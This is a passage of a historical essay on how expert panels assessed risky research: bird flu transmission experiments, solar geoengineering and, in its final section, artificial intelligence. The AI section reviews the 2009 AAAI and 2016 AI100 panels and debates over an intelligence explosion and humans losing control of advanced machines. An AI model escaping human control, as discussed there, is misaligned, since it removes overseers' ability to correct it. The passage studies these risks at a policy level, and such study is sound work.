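| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and somebody must notice the exposure |
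| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Future experiments may not have this result |

Fouchier did not state the factors of 4 and 3.4, which follow from his decisions to leave out bacterial infections and to count risk per worker. He had a reasonable case for including local precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an impartial assessor should make some allowance for them, and had already listed better containment and vaccination among the reasons their first figures might be too high.

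Multiplying all the factors together is valid only if each safeguard works whether or not the others have failed. An infection that nobody notices would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine, and so would a sample that someone carried out of the building by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. In each, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated, so the original laboratory's precautions couldn't protect people in the next one.

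Fouchier's best evidence was that researchers in his field had studied how influenza viruses spread between animals for a decade without a reported infection. He also thought the next pandemic was far more likely to begin in nature, because natural pandemics had occurred roughly every 30 years. The most awkward case for him was the H1N1 influenza that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence, which some people blame on a laboratory. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened and that containment was poor at the time. The record for other viruses is worse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* mentions three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in 2003 and 2004.

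Fouchier also argued that his viruses were adapted to laboratory animals and would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought this undercut the reason for the experiments, which was to learn which natural viruses threaten humans. If only a quarter of such experiments produced a virus dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the results would concern the wrong viruses. They also noted that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Michael Imperiale, a board member, said in 2012 that the first version of the paper gave a more alarming impression than Fouchier's later account. That supports the NIH's claim that the board had learned something new by March, but it also means the board had depended on the experimenter to tell it how dangerous the virus was.

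Small differences in yearly risk matter more when many laboratories do the work. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance that at least one infected worker from 30 laboratories would carry a virus into the community over ten years. The chance was 45 per cent at the infection rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used, but 0.03 per cent at Fouchier's.

Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, received NIH and European Union funding for that work, and held a related patent. His estimate was much lower than the other side's, as anyone suspicious of insiders would expect. But the two sides had opposite commitments and each had chosen its own inputs, so the obvious next step was to get an estimate from someone else.

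### The 2016 assessment and the board's advice

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of this kind of research. The firm estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious.

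Gryphon's figure covers the whole country, while the earlier ones were for a single laboratory. Going by Klotz's numbers, the NIH was funding about 15 laboratories that did such work. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method gives a yearly chance of roughly 0.15 to 1.5 per cent, and Fouchier's gives at most about one in 2 billion. Gryphon's range is therefore a little below the outsiders' and at least 40,000 times higher than the insider's. The comparison is rough, and Fouchier's figure was meant only for laboratories as careful as his own. But Gryphon worked for an agency that funded the experiments, so it is unlikely to have inflated the danger to please its client.

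Nobody had good data for some of the most important inputs. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), an article on the project by two members of the firm, called for more basic research on laboratory accidents. Without that research, an assessor has little way to tell whether sealed cabinets and training cut infections tenfold, as Fouchier had assumed, or hardly at all.

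The biosecurity board used the study to prepare its May 2016 advice. The board concluded that only a small subset of these experiments carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that some should not go ahead if their benefits could not justify the risks. It recommended a review before funding instead of a general ban. The White House issued similar guidance in January 2017, and the NIH lifted its funding pause that December.

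That approach lasted, with revisions, until 2026. On July 20 the White House approved a much stricter policy to replace the 2024 rules, as ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of work, including experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or better at evading immunity. The ban also covers research on mirror life. A Chinese report on the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

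Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, told reporters the wording was so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the researchers affected, said the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

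The policy also changes who judges a proposed experiment. Funding agencies had reviewed such projects themselves, but they must now set up a government board to do it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, which gave mid-November as the planned starting date. The board will send its recommendation to the agency considering the grant.

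## Geoengineering, 2009 to 2026: agreement on the dangers, disagreement on research

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate reflection of sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. Official reports often call it solar radiation modification. The bird flu panels had two finished papers to judge, but reviewers of solar geoengineering have had to judge a technology that exists mainly in computer models. Insiders and outsiders have described much the same dangers and have disagreed mostly about whether anyone should study the idea further.

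### How it would work and what could go wrong

On average, the Earth absorbs about 235 watts of sunlight per square metre. According to the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009), a 1 per cent change in this would alter the surface temperature by about 1.8°C. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by about 3°C. Cancelling that warming would therefore mean reflecting 4/235, or roughly 1.7 per cent, of the sunlight the planet now absorbs.

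In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread fine reflective particles high in the atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds to whiten them. Reflecting sunlight could cool the planet within a few years, while removing carbon dioxide from the air would take decades.

The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) warns that the technique would reduce worldwide rainfall more than the same cooling from lower greenhouse gas levels would. Changes in rainfall could get worse in some regions, and current models cannot reliably show which. Spraying particles in only one hemisphere could disrupt the tropical rains. The oceans would also keep becoming more acidic, because the carbon dioxide would remain.

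The particles soon fall out of the air, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades or even centuries. A pause of a few months would have little effect, but if the spraying stopped for good, temperatures would climb within a decade or two to roughly where they would have been without it. If the particles had been offsetting 1.5°C of warming, the world would warm more in those ten or twenty years than it has since the late nineteenth century (about 1.24°C). Many ecosystems could not adapt that quickly.

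Some of the dangers are political. One country might start spraying without the consent of others, or governments might use the prospect of a technical fix as an excuse to delay cutting emissions, a worry known as moral hazard. Some critics also see research itself as part of the hazard because they think it creates momentum towards use, so in their view a panel that recommends more research has already taken a side.

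### Six reviews and their members

The Royal Society set up its first review of geoengineering in 2008. The review's 12 members had to help governments decide which methods, if any, deserved research or use, so they were free to reject them all.

In March 2010, according to CleanTechies, about 175 scientists, environmentalists, philosophers and policy specialists met at Asilomar, reusing the site and name of the 1975 meeting on gene splicing. The invitation letter, quoted by OCB (2017), asked them to propose ways to minimise the risks of experiments on climate intervention. Like the biologists of 1975, they were asked how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. In *Asilomar Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, MacCracken (2009), who chaired the organising committee, promised that the funding would come from bodies with no particular view of the outcome.

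Two American committees followed. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Engineering* (2015), NASA, the weather and energy agencies and the intelligence services requested and paid for the first. It carried out a technical evaluation of a few methods. The National Academies asked the second, which reported in 2021, to develop a research agenda and recommend rules, which left it little room to conclude that there should be no research.

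In 2023 the European Commission asked its chief scientific advisers to assess the risks and opportunities of solar geoengineering. A working group reviews the evidence and the advisers then write the recommendations, according to SAPEA (2025), a presentation by the network of academies that gathers evidence for the advisers. The evidence review and the recommendations came out on December 9, 2024, along with an opinion from the Commission's ethics group (AE Cardiff, *Solar Radiation Modification*, 2024).

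The Royal Society's 2025 briefing had a narrower remit. The panel's 11 members dealt mainly with climate science and added a short chapter on governance with help from outside authors.

The table gives the minimum number of panel members who had published on geoengineering or received money to study it before their review appeared. The counts come from biographies, declared funding and published work. For the two earliest panels, they include members who had worked on removing carbon dioxide, which was also called geoengineering at the time.

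| Review | Members with earlier geoengineering work | Remit | Hazard finding | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, 2009 | At least 4 of 12 | Which methods, if any, merit research or use | Considerable uncertainty and added risks; the cooling might need upkeep for centuries | More research; no use with effects across borders before rules exist |
| Asilomar conference, 2010 | Unknown, of about 175 participants | How to limit the risks of experiments | Too little knowledge to say whether any method is viable | More research |
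| US committee, 2015 | At least 5 of 16 | Technical evaluation of a few methods | Environmental and other risks, poorly understood | No use at a scale that alters the climate; more research |
| US committee, 2021 | At least 7 of 16 | A research agenda and rules for research | Many unanswered questions about risks and side effects | A cautious public research programme |
| European advisers and evidence group, 2024 | At least 15 of 20 in the evidence group | Risks, opportunities and governance of research and use | Uncertain cooling, possible regional harm, daunting problems of control | A moratorium on use in the EU; research under ethical rules |
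| Royal Society, 2025 | At least 4 of 11 | Climate effects and risks | Could offset many effects of warming if countries coordinate, and worsen some regional climates if they do not | At most a supplement to cutting emissions; a broad international assessment before any use |

The official biographies omit some of the panel members' work on geoengineering. In the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015), the entry for Philip Rasch, a climate modeller at a government laboratory, does not mention geoengineering, although a fund financed by Bill Gates had given him $600,000. In the National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), six biographies mention the members' work on geoengineering, but the entry for a seventh member, the lawyer Albert Lin, does not mention that he had written about moral hazard.

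Not everyone in these counts was an insider. One of the five in 2015 was James Fleming, a historian who had written a sceptical book about attempts to control the weather and climate. The European group included Aarti Gupta, a political scientist who had called for a ban on public funding for the technology. Far fewer members depended on solar geoengineering for their research or income, so none of these was an insider-only panel. Three of the 11 people who wrote the 2025 briefing declared relevant funding: Jim Haywood, Matthew Henry and Pete Irvine. Irvine had also done paid consulting for organisations involved in the field. Yet a statement directly below these declarations reports no financial relationships that could be seen as a conflict.

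### The "geoclique"

Critics of the early reviews thought the same few people kept turning up. They called this group the "geoclique", a name that ETC Group, Biofuelwatch and the Heinrich Böll Foundation used as a heading in a joint report. David Keith, a physicist then at Harvard, and Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science in California, were at its centre.

The most detailed version of the charge appeared in the Guardian in February 2012, and Common Dreams (2012) reproduces much of it. Gates had given Keith and Caldeira more than $4.6 million to run a research fund. Nearly half of what they had spent went to their own work. They used another $300,000 to help pay for three reviews of geoengineering, and they sat on each panel or gave it evidence. All three reviews strongly recommended more research. The newspaper also examined eight major inquiries from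 the previous three years and found that seven of the panels included at least one of Keith, Caldeira, Rasch and Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, wrote that these scientists "dominate virtually every inquiry into geoengineering". Others complained, in a letter published by the Climate Social Science Network, that white men from rich countries, funded by technology billionaires, still dominate advocacy for research.

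The scientists and their defenders had several answers. Legal Planet's *Geoengineering and Conflicts of Interest?* (2012) pointed out that Keith and Caldeira both wanted deep cuts in emissions first, and that scientists in every field think governments should fund more of their work. Keith told MIT Technology Review, "I'm not saying it will work, and I'm not saying we should do it", but thought it reckless not to find out. The 2009 panel, which included both men, was open about the dangers. The Royal Society's press release, *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009), called the technologies "potentially dangerous and unproven".

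A later survey of specialists offers some support for this defence. *Expert judgements on solar geoengineering research priorities and challenges* (Irvine, Burns and colleagues, 2021) asked them to describe their ideal future climate policy. Only 40 per cent of the most published specialists included solar geoengineering, compared with 70 per cent of those with fewer papers. Keith and Caldeira co-wrote the survey, so it was hardly an independent check, but the result would not help anyone trying to promote solar geoengineering.

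Defenders also argued that few other people had the necessary knowledge, which was largely true in 2009, when the field was tiny. But a panel can hear from experts without giving them a vote, and the shortage of experts does not explain why two of them helped finance reviews of their own subject.

The scientists' reply is convincing about the hazard but much less so about research. Keith and Caldeira could benefit from research on solar geoengineering even if no one ever used it. A finding that the technology was dangerous, poorly understood and in need of investigation suited them at least as well as a reassuring one. Keith's company, Carbon Engineering, is not evidence that he needed the technology to be used, because its business was removing carbon dioxide from the air. If material interest shaped these reviews, it probably did so through their recommendation for more research.

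More people have taken part in these assessments since then, but some names recur. John Shepherd and John Pyle, both members of the 2009 group, reviewed the 2025 briefing before publication. For gaps in the research, the briefing cites *World Climate Research Programme lighthouse activity* (2025), whose lead author, Haywood, helped write the briefing. Two of that article's other authors, Trude Storelvmo and Simone Tilmes, served on the European evidence group. Outsiders also have to read insiders' papers because, as the group's chairs acknowledge in SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), people who do this research, mainly modellers, produce most of the published literature.

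### The critics' own assessments

Opponents of solar geoengineering have also chosen who would judge it. In January 2022 Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and 15 co-authors proposed an international "non-use agreement" under which governments would refuse to fund the technology's development or grant patents on it, ban outdoor experiments, never deploy it, and oppose it in international institutions. Most of them studied politics, law or environmental policy. They argued that the risks were poorly understood, that no fair system of global control was currently possible, and that the mere prospect of the technology would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

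The proposal was also an open letter, and hundreds of scientists had signed it by the end of the year. Climate Desk's *Can Geoengineering Fix the Climate?* (2022) used their number in its headline as evidence of scientific doubt. But people signed because they already agreed, so the signatures are weak evidence of what a group with mixed views would have decided. The same is true of a rival letter from February 2023, in which more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, asked for more research.

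Biermann's group argued soundly about politics, which its members knew more about than most climate modellers. Its proposal was weaker on evidence, because a ban on outdoor tests would make it harder to learn whether some of the feared physical effects are real. The group would reply that no small test could settle the main questions, which concern the whole planet and the behaviour of governments over many decades. That is a good reason to expect little from experiments, but it does not show that all of them are harmful.

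The 2025 review led by Martin Siegert, a glaciologist at the University of Exeter, was closer to a technical assessment. About 40 scientists, most of them specialists in the polar regions, examined five proposals for the Arctic and Antarctic:

- spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere
- hanging huge curtains in the sea to keep warm water away from glaciers
- thickening sea ice or making it more reflective
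- pumping water out from under ice sheets
- fertilising the polar oceans so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide

The researchers judged each proposal on its effectiveness, feasibility, side effects, cost and governance, and on whether anyone could deploy it at a useful scale in time. They concluded that none of the proposals passed. They thought each would cost at least $10 billion and that pursuing them would distract governments from cutting emissions.

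Researchers who study such interventions objected. Irvine complained that the review listed the drawbacks of solar geoengineering without weighing its potential to reduce the risks of climate change. Others answered that missing evidence was a reason to do research, not to stop it. Irvine's objection is serious because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a stable climate might be tolerable if the alternative were the loss of an ice sheet. It is a weaker defence of the sea curtains, because the reviewers doubted that anyone could build and maintain them. Polar scientists who have worked from ships among icebergs have knowledge about that which most climate modellers lack.

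Siegert's co-authors were mainly downstream scientists, and few had anything to gain from the technologies. But they chose themselves and were not required to include anyone who disagreed. Anyone who knew their views could have predicted their verdict about as easily as Keith and Caldeira's call for more research. ETC Group (2009) was even more predictable, since it attacked the Royal Society's first report in August 2009, before its publication on September 1. But the same campaigners had largely welcomed the academies' report on nanotechnology in 2004, so they did not oppose every scientific review on principle.

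Outsiders are much less predictable when somebody else picks them. Steven Hamburg of the Environmental Defense Fund sat on the 2015 American committee, and Peter Frumhoff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and arms-control group, sat on the 2021 one. Both committees recommended research. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist on the 2015 committee, joined in that recommendation even though he called the idea of reflecting sunlight "barking mad" in Slate when the report appeared.

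### Two experiments that stayed on the ground

Two outside reviews considered actual experiments, and in both cases the researchers had planned to go ahead.

SPICE was a British university project on how to deliver particles to the stratosphere. Its engineers planned a test for October 2011 in which they would fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose to it. The water would have had no effect on the climate. Before releasing the money for the test, the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, asked a panel to review it. Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist at Durham University, chaired the panel, and the other members had experience in atmospheric science, aerospace engineering, social science and environmental campaigning.

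The panel had five criteria. It was satisfied that the team had dealt with the safety risks and would obey regulations. It wanted more work on the other three, which were how the team explained the project's purpose, how it would consider later uses of the technology, and how it would find out what the public thought. The council postponed the test in September 2011, while campaign groups demanded its cancellation. The project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application filed by two people connected with the project.

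The patent application suggests that the panel was right to ask about later uses, which a review of physical safety alone would have missed. Watson's decision to give up his own team's experiment is evidence that insiders can be cautious too.

Harvard's SCoPEx, which Keith led with the chemist Frank Keutsch, was more ambitious. The team wanted to release a little mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. *Engineering the Climate* (2022) describes the excitement in 2018, when *Nature* announced a "first sun-dimming experiment" and pictured a researcher holding a tube of calcium carbonate, an ingredient of toothpaste.

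In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee for its balloon experiment, first chaired by Louise Bedsworth, who ran a California state agency. Its members worked in law, public policy, social science and climate science. Several had written about geoengineering, but none belonged to the experimental team. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. In March 2021 the committee advised the team to wait until it had consulted people in Sweden, and the team agreed. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

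Neither panel stopped a test on the grounds that it would damage the environment. The outsiders accepted that the immediate physical hazard was small, but they cared more than the researchers did about where the work might lead and whose consent it needed. The panels' remits encouraged this, since the British funder had included those questions in its criteria. A panel asked only about safety would probably have approved the balloon flights, regardless of who its members were.

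### Where membership made a difference

At least three-quarters of the European evidence group's members had worked on geoengineering, yet its account of the dangers was among the bleakest of the six. This suggests that experience in the field did not make reviewers complacent. The group's chairs warned that it was "self-selected", and that some members performed "the very research others consider should be prohibited".

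The Royal Society's 2025 briefing is the best comparison for the European document. The two appeared ten months apart, had the same title and drew on much of the same literature. Both groups warned of uneven effects on rainfall, a long commitment to spraying and rapid warming if it stopped. But the British group had "high confidence" that solar geoengineering could mask global warming, and thought it could relieve many of the harms if countries coordinated its use. The European group was much more doubtful that countries would coordinate.

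Nearly all the British members were physical scientists, while 11 of the 20 members of the European group worked mainly in the social sciences, law or philosophy. A modeller can simulate coordinated spraying by specifying where the particles go each year, but a political scientist will ask which governments would keep that up for a century. Membership therefore seems to have affected the assumptions the panels accepted more than their view of the physics. The difference may also reflect their remits, because the Commission had asked the European group about governance as well as climate.

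The British group also sent a poll on the different methods to 50 specialists, and 22 replied. It asked them to rate each method's risks, but left those ratings out after the briefing's reviewers raised concerns about how to interpret them. That was probably prudent with so few replies, but it removed the only direct measure of how dangerous people in the field thought each method was.

A review can reject the technology and still leave room for research. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper, and de Richter (2026) posted its findings to an online discussion group under the title *UNEP*. The working paper found that current science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change, and described research as a "limited scientific inquiry" that needs global oversight. David Hawkins, another member of the group, replied that the paper also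 recognised the value of research and the risks of not doing it.

The research being funded has also changed since the Gates fund paid for computer models and meetings. In June 2026 four climate scientists, all members of national academies, complained that a "new tsunami of funding" was going mostly to the engineering needed for deployment rather than to the scientific foundations, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Future panels will need to distinguish between academic modellers and companies that sell the means to do solar geoengineering, because only the modellers can earn a living from showing that it would be dangerous.

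## Artificial intelligence, 2008 to 2016: researchers find little to fear

In February 2009, a year before the geoengineering conference at Asilomar, a smaller group met there to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that tries to make machines learn, reason and decide. AI was already in everyday use, for instance in robot vacuum cleaners and in software that helped lifeguards spot drowning swimmers. People outside the field worried most about a machine clever enough to escape human control, but no such machine existed and nobody knew how to build one.

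The usual argument for that worry came from the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design an even better one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the idea that this would end the human era, and called the turning point the Singularity.

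### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz felt the field would eventually have to respond to people who were "very concerned about the rise of intelligent machines".

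AAAI asked the panel to consider whether machines might match or surpass human abilities, and to review and respond to fears that people could lose control of them. This worst case was on the panel's agenda from the start, whereas the biologists of 1975 had left much of what worried the public off theirs.

The AAAI panel was insider-only, since all but one or two of its 25 listed members, including the chairs, were AI researchers. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who had written about AI for decades, came closest to being an outsider. Later accounts also mention legal scholars, but the closest match on AAAI's list is Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist who studied legal reasoning. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) noticed that nobody from their own field, machine ethics, had taken part.

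David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago, led a subgroup on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe led another on disruptive advances in the shorter term, and David Waltz led the third, on ethics and law. After months of discussion by phone and email, 19 members met in private at Asilomar on February 21 and 22. In July the chairs and six other members presented their findings at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, in an hour-long session listed in its *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*.

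### "The overall comfort of scientists"

That August, the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), in which they described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted people to focus more on problems they could act on soon.

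The panelists took several of those problems seriously. They expected criminals and hostile governments to use AI in malicious software that could study a person for a long time and then act in secret. They wanted research on this even before there was evidence of such crimes. They also asked for better ways to establish in advance everything a complex system might do. The New York Times reported that they thought robots able to kill without human control already existed or soon would. None of this was good publicity for AI, so the panel was not simply protecting the field's image.

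But the chairs gave almost no reasons for the reassurance they wanted to offer. Their report contained no probabilities or dates, and no argument against Good's reasoning. Journalists learned more from the July briefing. Campbell (2009) reported in the New Scientist article *Smart machines* that the members all thought human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself.

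That was a reasonable argument about the next few years, but it gave less reason for general comfort, because the low end of the range was 2029. The estimates differed by a factor of 50, a spread that mainly reflects how little the experts knew.

McAllester himself was uneasy about the idea of a Singularity. He told Lance Fortnow, a fellow computer scientist, that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually (Fortnow 2009, *The Singularity*). *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a newspaper article in which he called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester, who led the panel's work on loss of control, was therefore among its most worried members. The interim report mentioned that some panelists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, but it did not mention that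 a subgroup's chair expected one.

The chairs also said more about the people who held radical views than about their arguments. They grouped futurists with science-fiction writers and cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example of utopian thinking. Their only examples of catastrophic thinking were novels and films. The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the report did not name Good or explain where his argument failed. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture. His comparison may fairly describe some enthusiasts, but it does not address whether a machine could design a better machine.

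The New York Times expected a full report by the end of 2009, but it apparently never appeared. A book reprinted the interim report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and according to the abstract, the final version had still not come out. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel had only the chairs' report, the slides from the July briefing and a link to press coverage.

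### Critics and a defence

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's message in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He thought that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted the panel's main finding because he did not expect these machines to escape human control. But he feared what their owners would do with them, including putting masses of people out of work and building robot armies for dictators. He thought assurances that humans would stay in charge made it harder to debate these dangers.

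The 2012 book included two replies to the panel. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the panel's report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He wrote that one might still come soon, and mentioned deep learning, a way of training many-layered networks of simulated neurons, as a promising approach. He added that dismissing the possibility of human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The reply from Vinge, whose fiction had helped to spread the idea of the Singularity, was milder. He welcomed the panel's interest in collaboration between people and machines, and saw no need for anyone to be a lone voice of warning.

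The panel's best defence is that AI was progressing slowly. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. AI researchers in 2009 had no experiment to pause that was comparable to the ones biologists feared in 1975, which biologists could already do and had paused in some cases.

This defence justifies the panel's lack of urgency better than it justifies the panel's plan to reassure the public. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution would take as well as on when the problem will arrive. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.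 The panelists had partly accepted this point by asking for research on verification, but they did not say how long that research might take.

### Why many researchers changed their minds

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled a general sentiment among the panelists that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. They had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

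The main cause was that machines had begun to see and hear. For 50 years researchers had written programs for planning, searching and reasoning that worked only if someone supplied a description of the world. Robots could not produce that description themselves. Selman described Stanley, a driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, as driving around "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to decades of existing techniques, many of which then became useful.

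Much of the improvement came from deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed computing power and datasets several orders of magnitude larger. Selman noted that few people had predicted the advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. He also mentioned data gathered from large numbers of people online and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

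Barbara Grosz, another panel member, gave a slightly different account in a 2015 presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She listed among the panel's findings that a technical surprise such as deep learning might cause a jump in capabilities, and that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. The interim report did not mention deep learning and included little about disagreement. Andrew Ng, who worked on deep learning, was at Asilomar, so the members may well have discussed both, in which case the published summary was more reassuring than their discussion.

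Selman's list of causes included no arguments by outsiders. The people who had warned about AI were making much the same case in 2014 as in 2009, and researchers took it more seriously when their own programs began to work. AI researchers had far more money and prestige at stake in 2014, yet more of them were worried, which counts against material interest as the main explanation for the panel's calm. Familiarity explains the calm better, because people who had spent their careers watching AI disappoint its supporters found it hard to imagine that it would suddenly succeed. However, Selman was describing his impression of colleagues and had not surveyed them.

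Other signs of the change were public. In 2013 Russell chaired a session at the same international conference on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, names Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks, as one of the speakers and describes the discussion as "intense but cordial". Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had also been on the 2009 panel, later signed an open letter, quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial".

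The researchers did not fully adopt the outsiders' views. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, complained that talk of an intelligence explosion made AI sound like nuclear material that would start a runaway reaction if enough of it collected in one place. Selman wrote that researchers still had no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments, but it would be much harder to restrict something like face recognition, which already existed.

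### A North American city in 2030

The Asilomar panel led to a much longer project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host in 2014. AI100 would appoint a new panel about every five years, and Horvitz was one of its donors. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) proposed 18 topics, including loss of control. Horvitz asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise and what research would help. He also wondered how anxiety about this risk might slow or shut down important research.

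AI100's first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The panel's 17 members included Ryan Calo, a law professor, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist. Nearly all the others worked on AI or robotics, several of them for companies, so the panel was formally mixed but had a large majority of insiders.

A standing committee of seven had chosen the subject. It first chose large cities, then narrowed this to a typical North American city over the 15 years to 2030. The panel picked eight areas of city life, such as transport, health care and policing, so military uses fell outside the remit.

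The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the members thought nobody was likely to soon. They did expect AI to take over some jobs, and they warned that police software could lead to unjustified surveillance of innocent people. They recommended more expertise in government and more spending on research into fairness, privacy and security. But they warned that fear could slow AI or drive it underground, and that badly informed regulation would be "a tragic mistake".

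Some readers took the finding as broader reassurance. The Digital Trends article *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* began by suggesting that everyone could forget about robot attacks, at least for a while.

### Remit or membership?

The panel's assignment explains much of this. A panel asked about life in American cities over the next 15 years would probably not spend long on superintelligence, whoever its members were. "No imminent threat" was a sensible answer for that period.

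But the panel went further than its remit required. Its overview stated that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", a claim about possibility that was not limited to 2030. Russell wrote that he had never before seen serious AI researchers publicly deny that human-level or superhuman AI was possible, and that the panel offered no argument or evidence. He suspected its members of uniting to defend AI against what they saw as attacks.

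Russell's reading is a little harsh, since the sentence was about robots "in the movies", but his complaint about the missing argument is fair. The claim also fits poorly with the Asilomar panel's unanimous agreement in 2009 that human-level AI was possible in principle. Five members of that panel were among the 17 people who wrote the 2016 report: Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Tambe and Peter Stone, who chaired the 2016 group.

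Membership also influenced the remit. Four of the seven people on the standing committee, including Horvitz and Grosz, had been on the 2009 panel. The committee had Horvitz's list of 18 topics and chose a subject that left out loss of control. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) gives practical reasons for the choice. The committee had less time than planned and wanted to study technologies close to everyday use. The paper acknowledges that the shortage of time also made the panel less diverse than the committee wanted. The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment "by the people at the heart of technological developments in AI". A pessimistic argument was therefore unlikely to get a detailed answer.

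The outsiders on the panel apparently did not change this. They worked in law, economics and politics, and the report covered liability and employment at some length. None of them specialised in whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The narrow question in 2016 can't be the whole explanation, because the 2009 panel's remit explicitly included loss of control and its findings were also reassuring.

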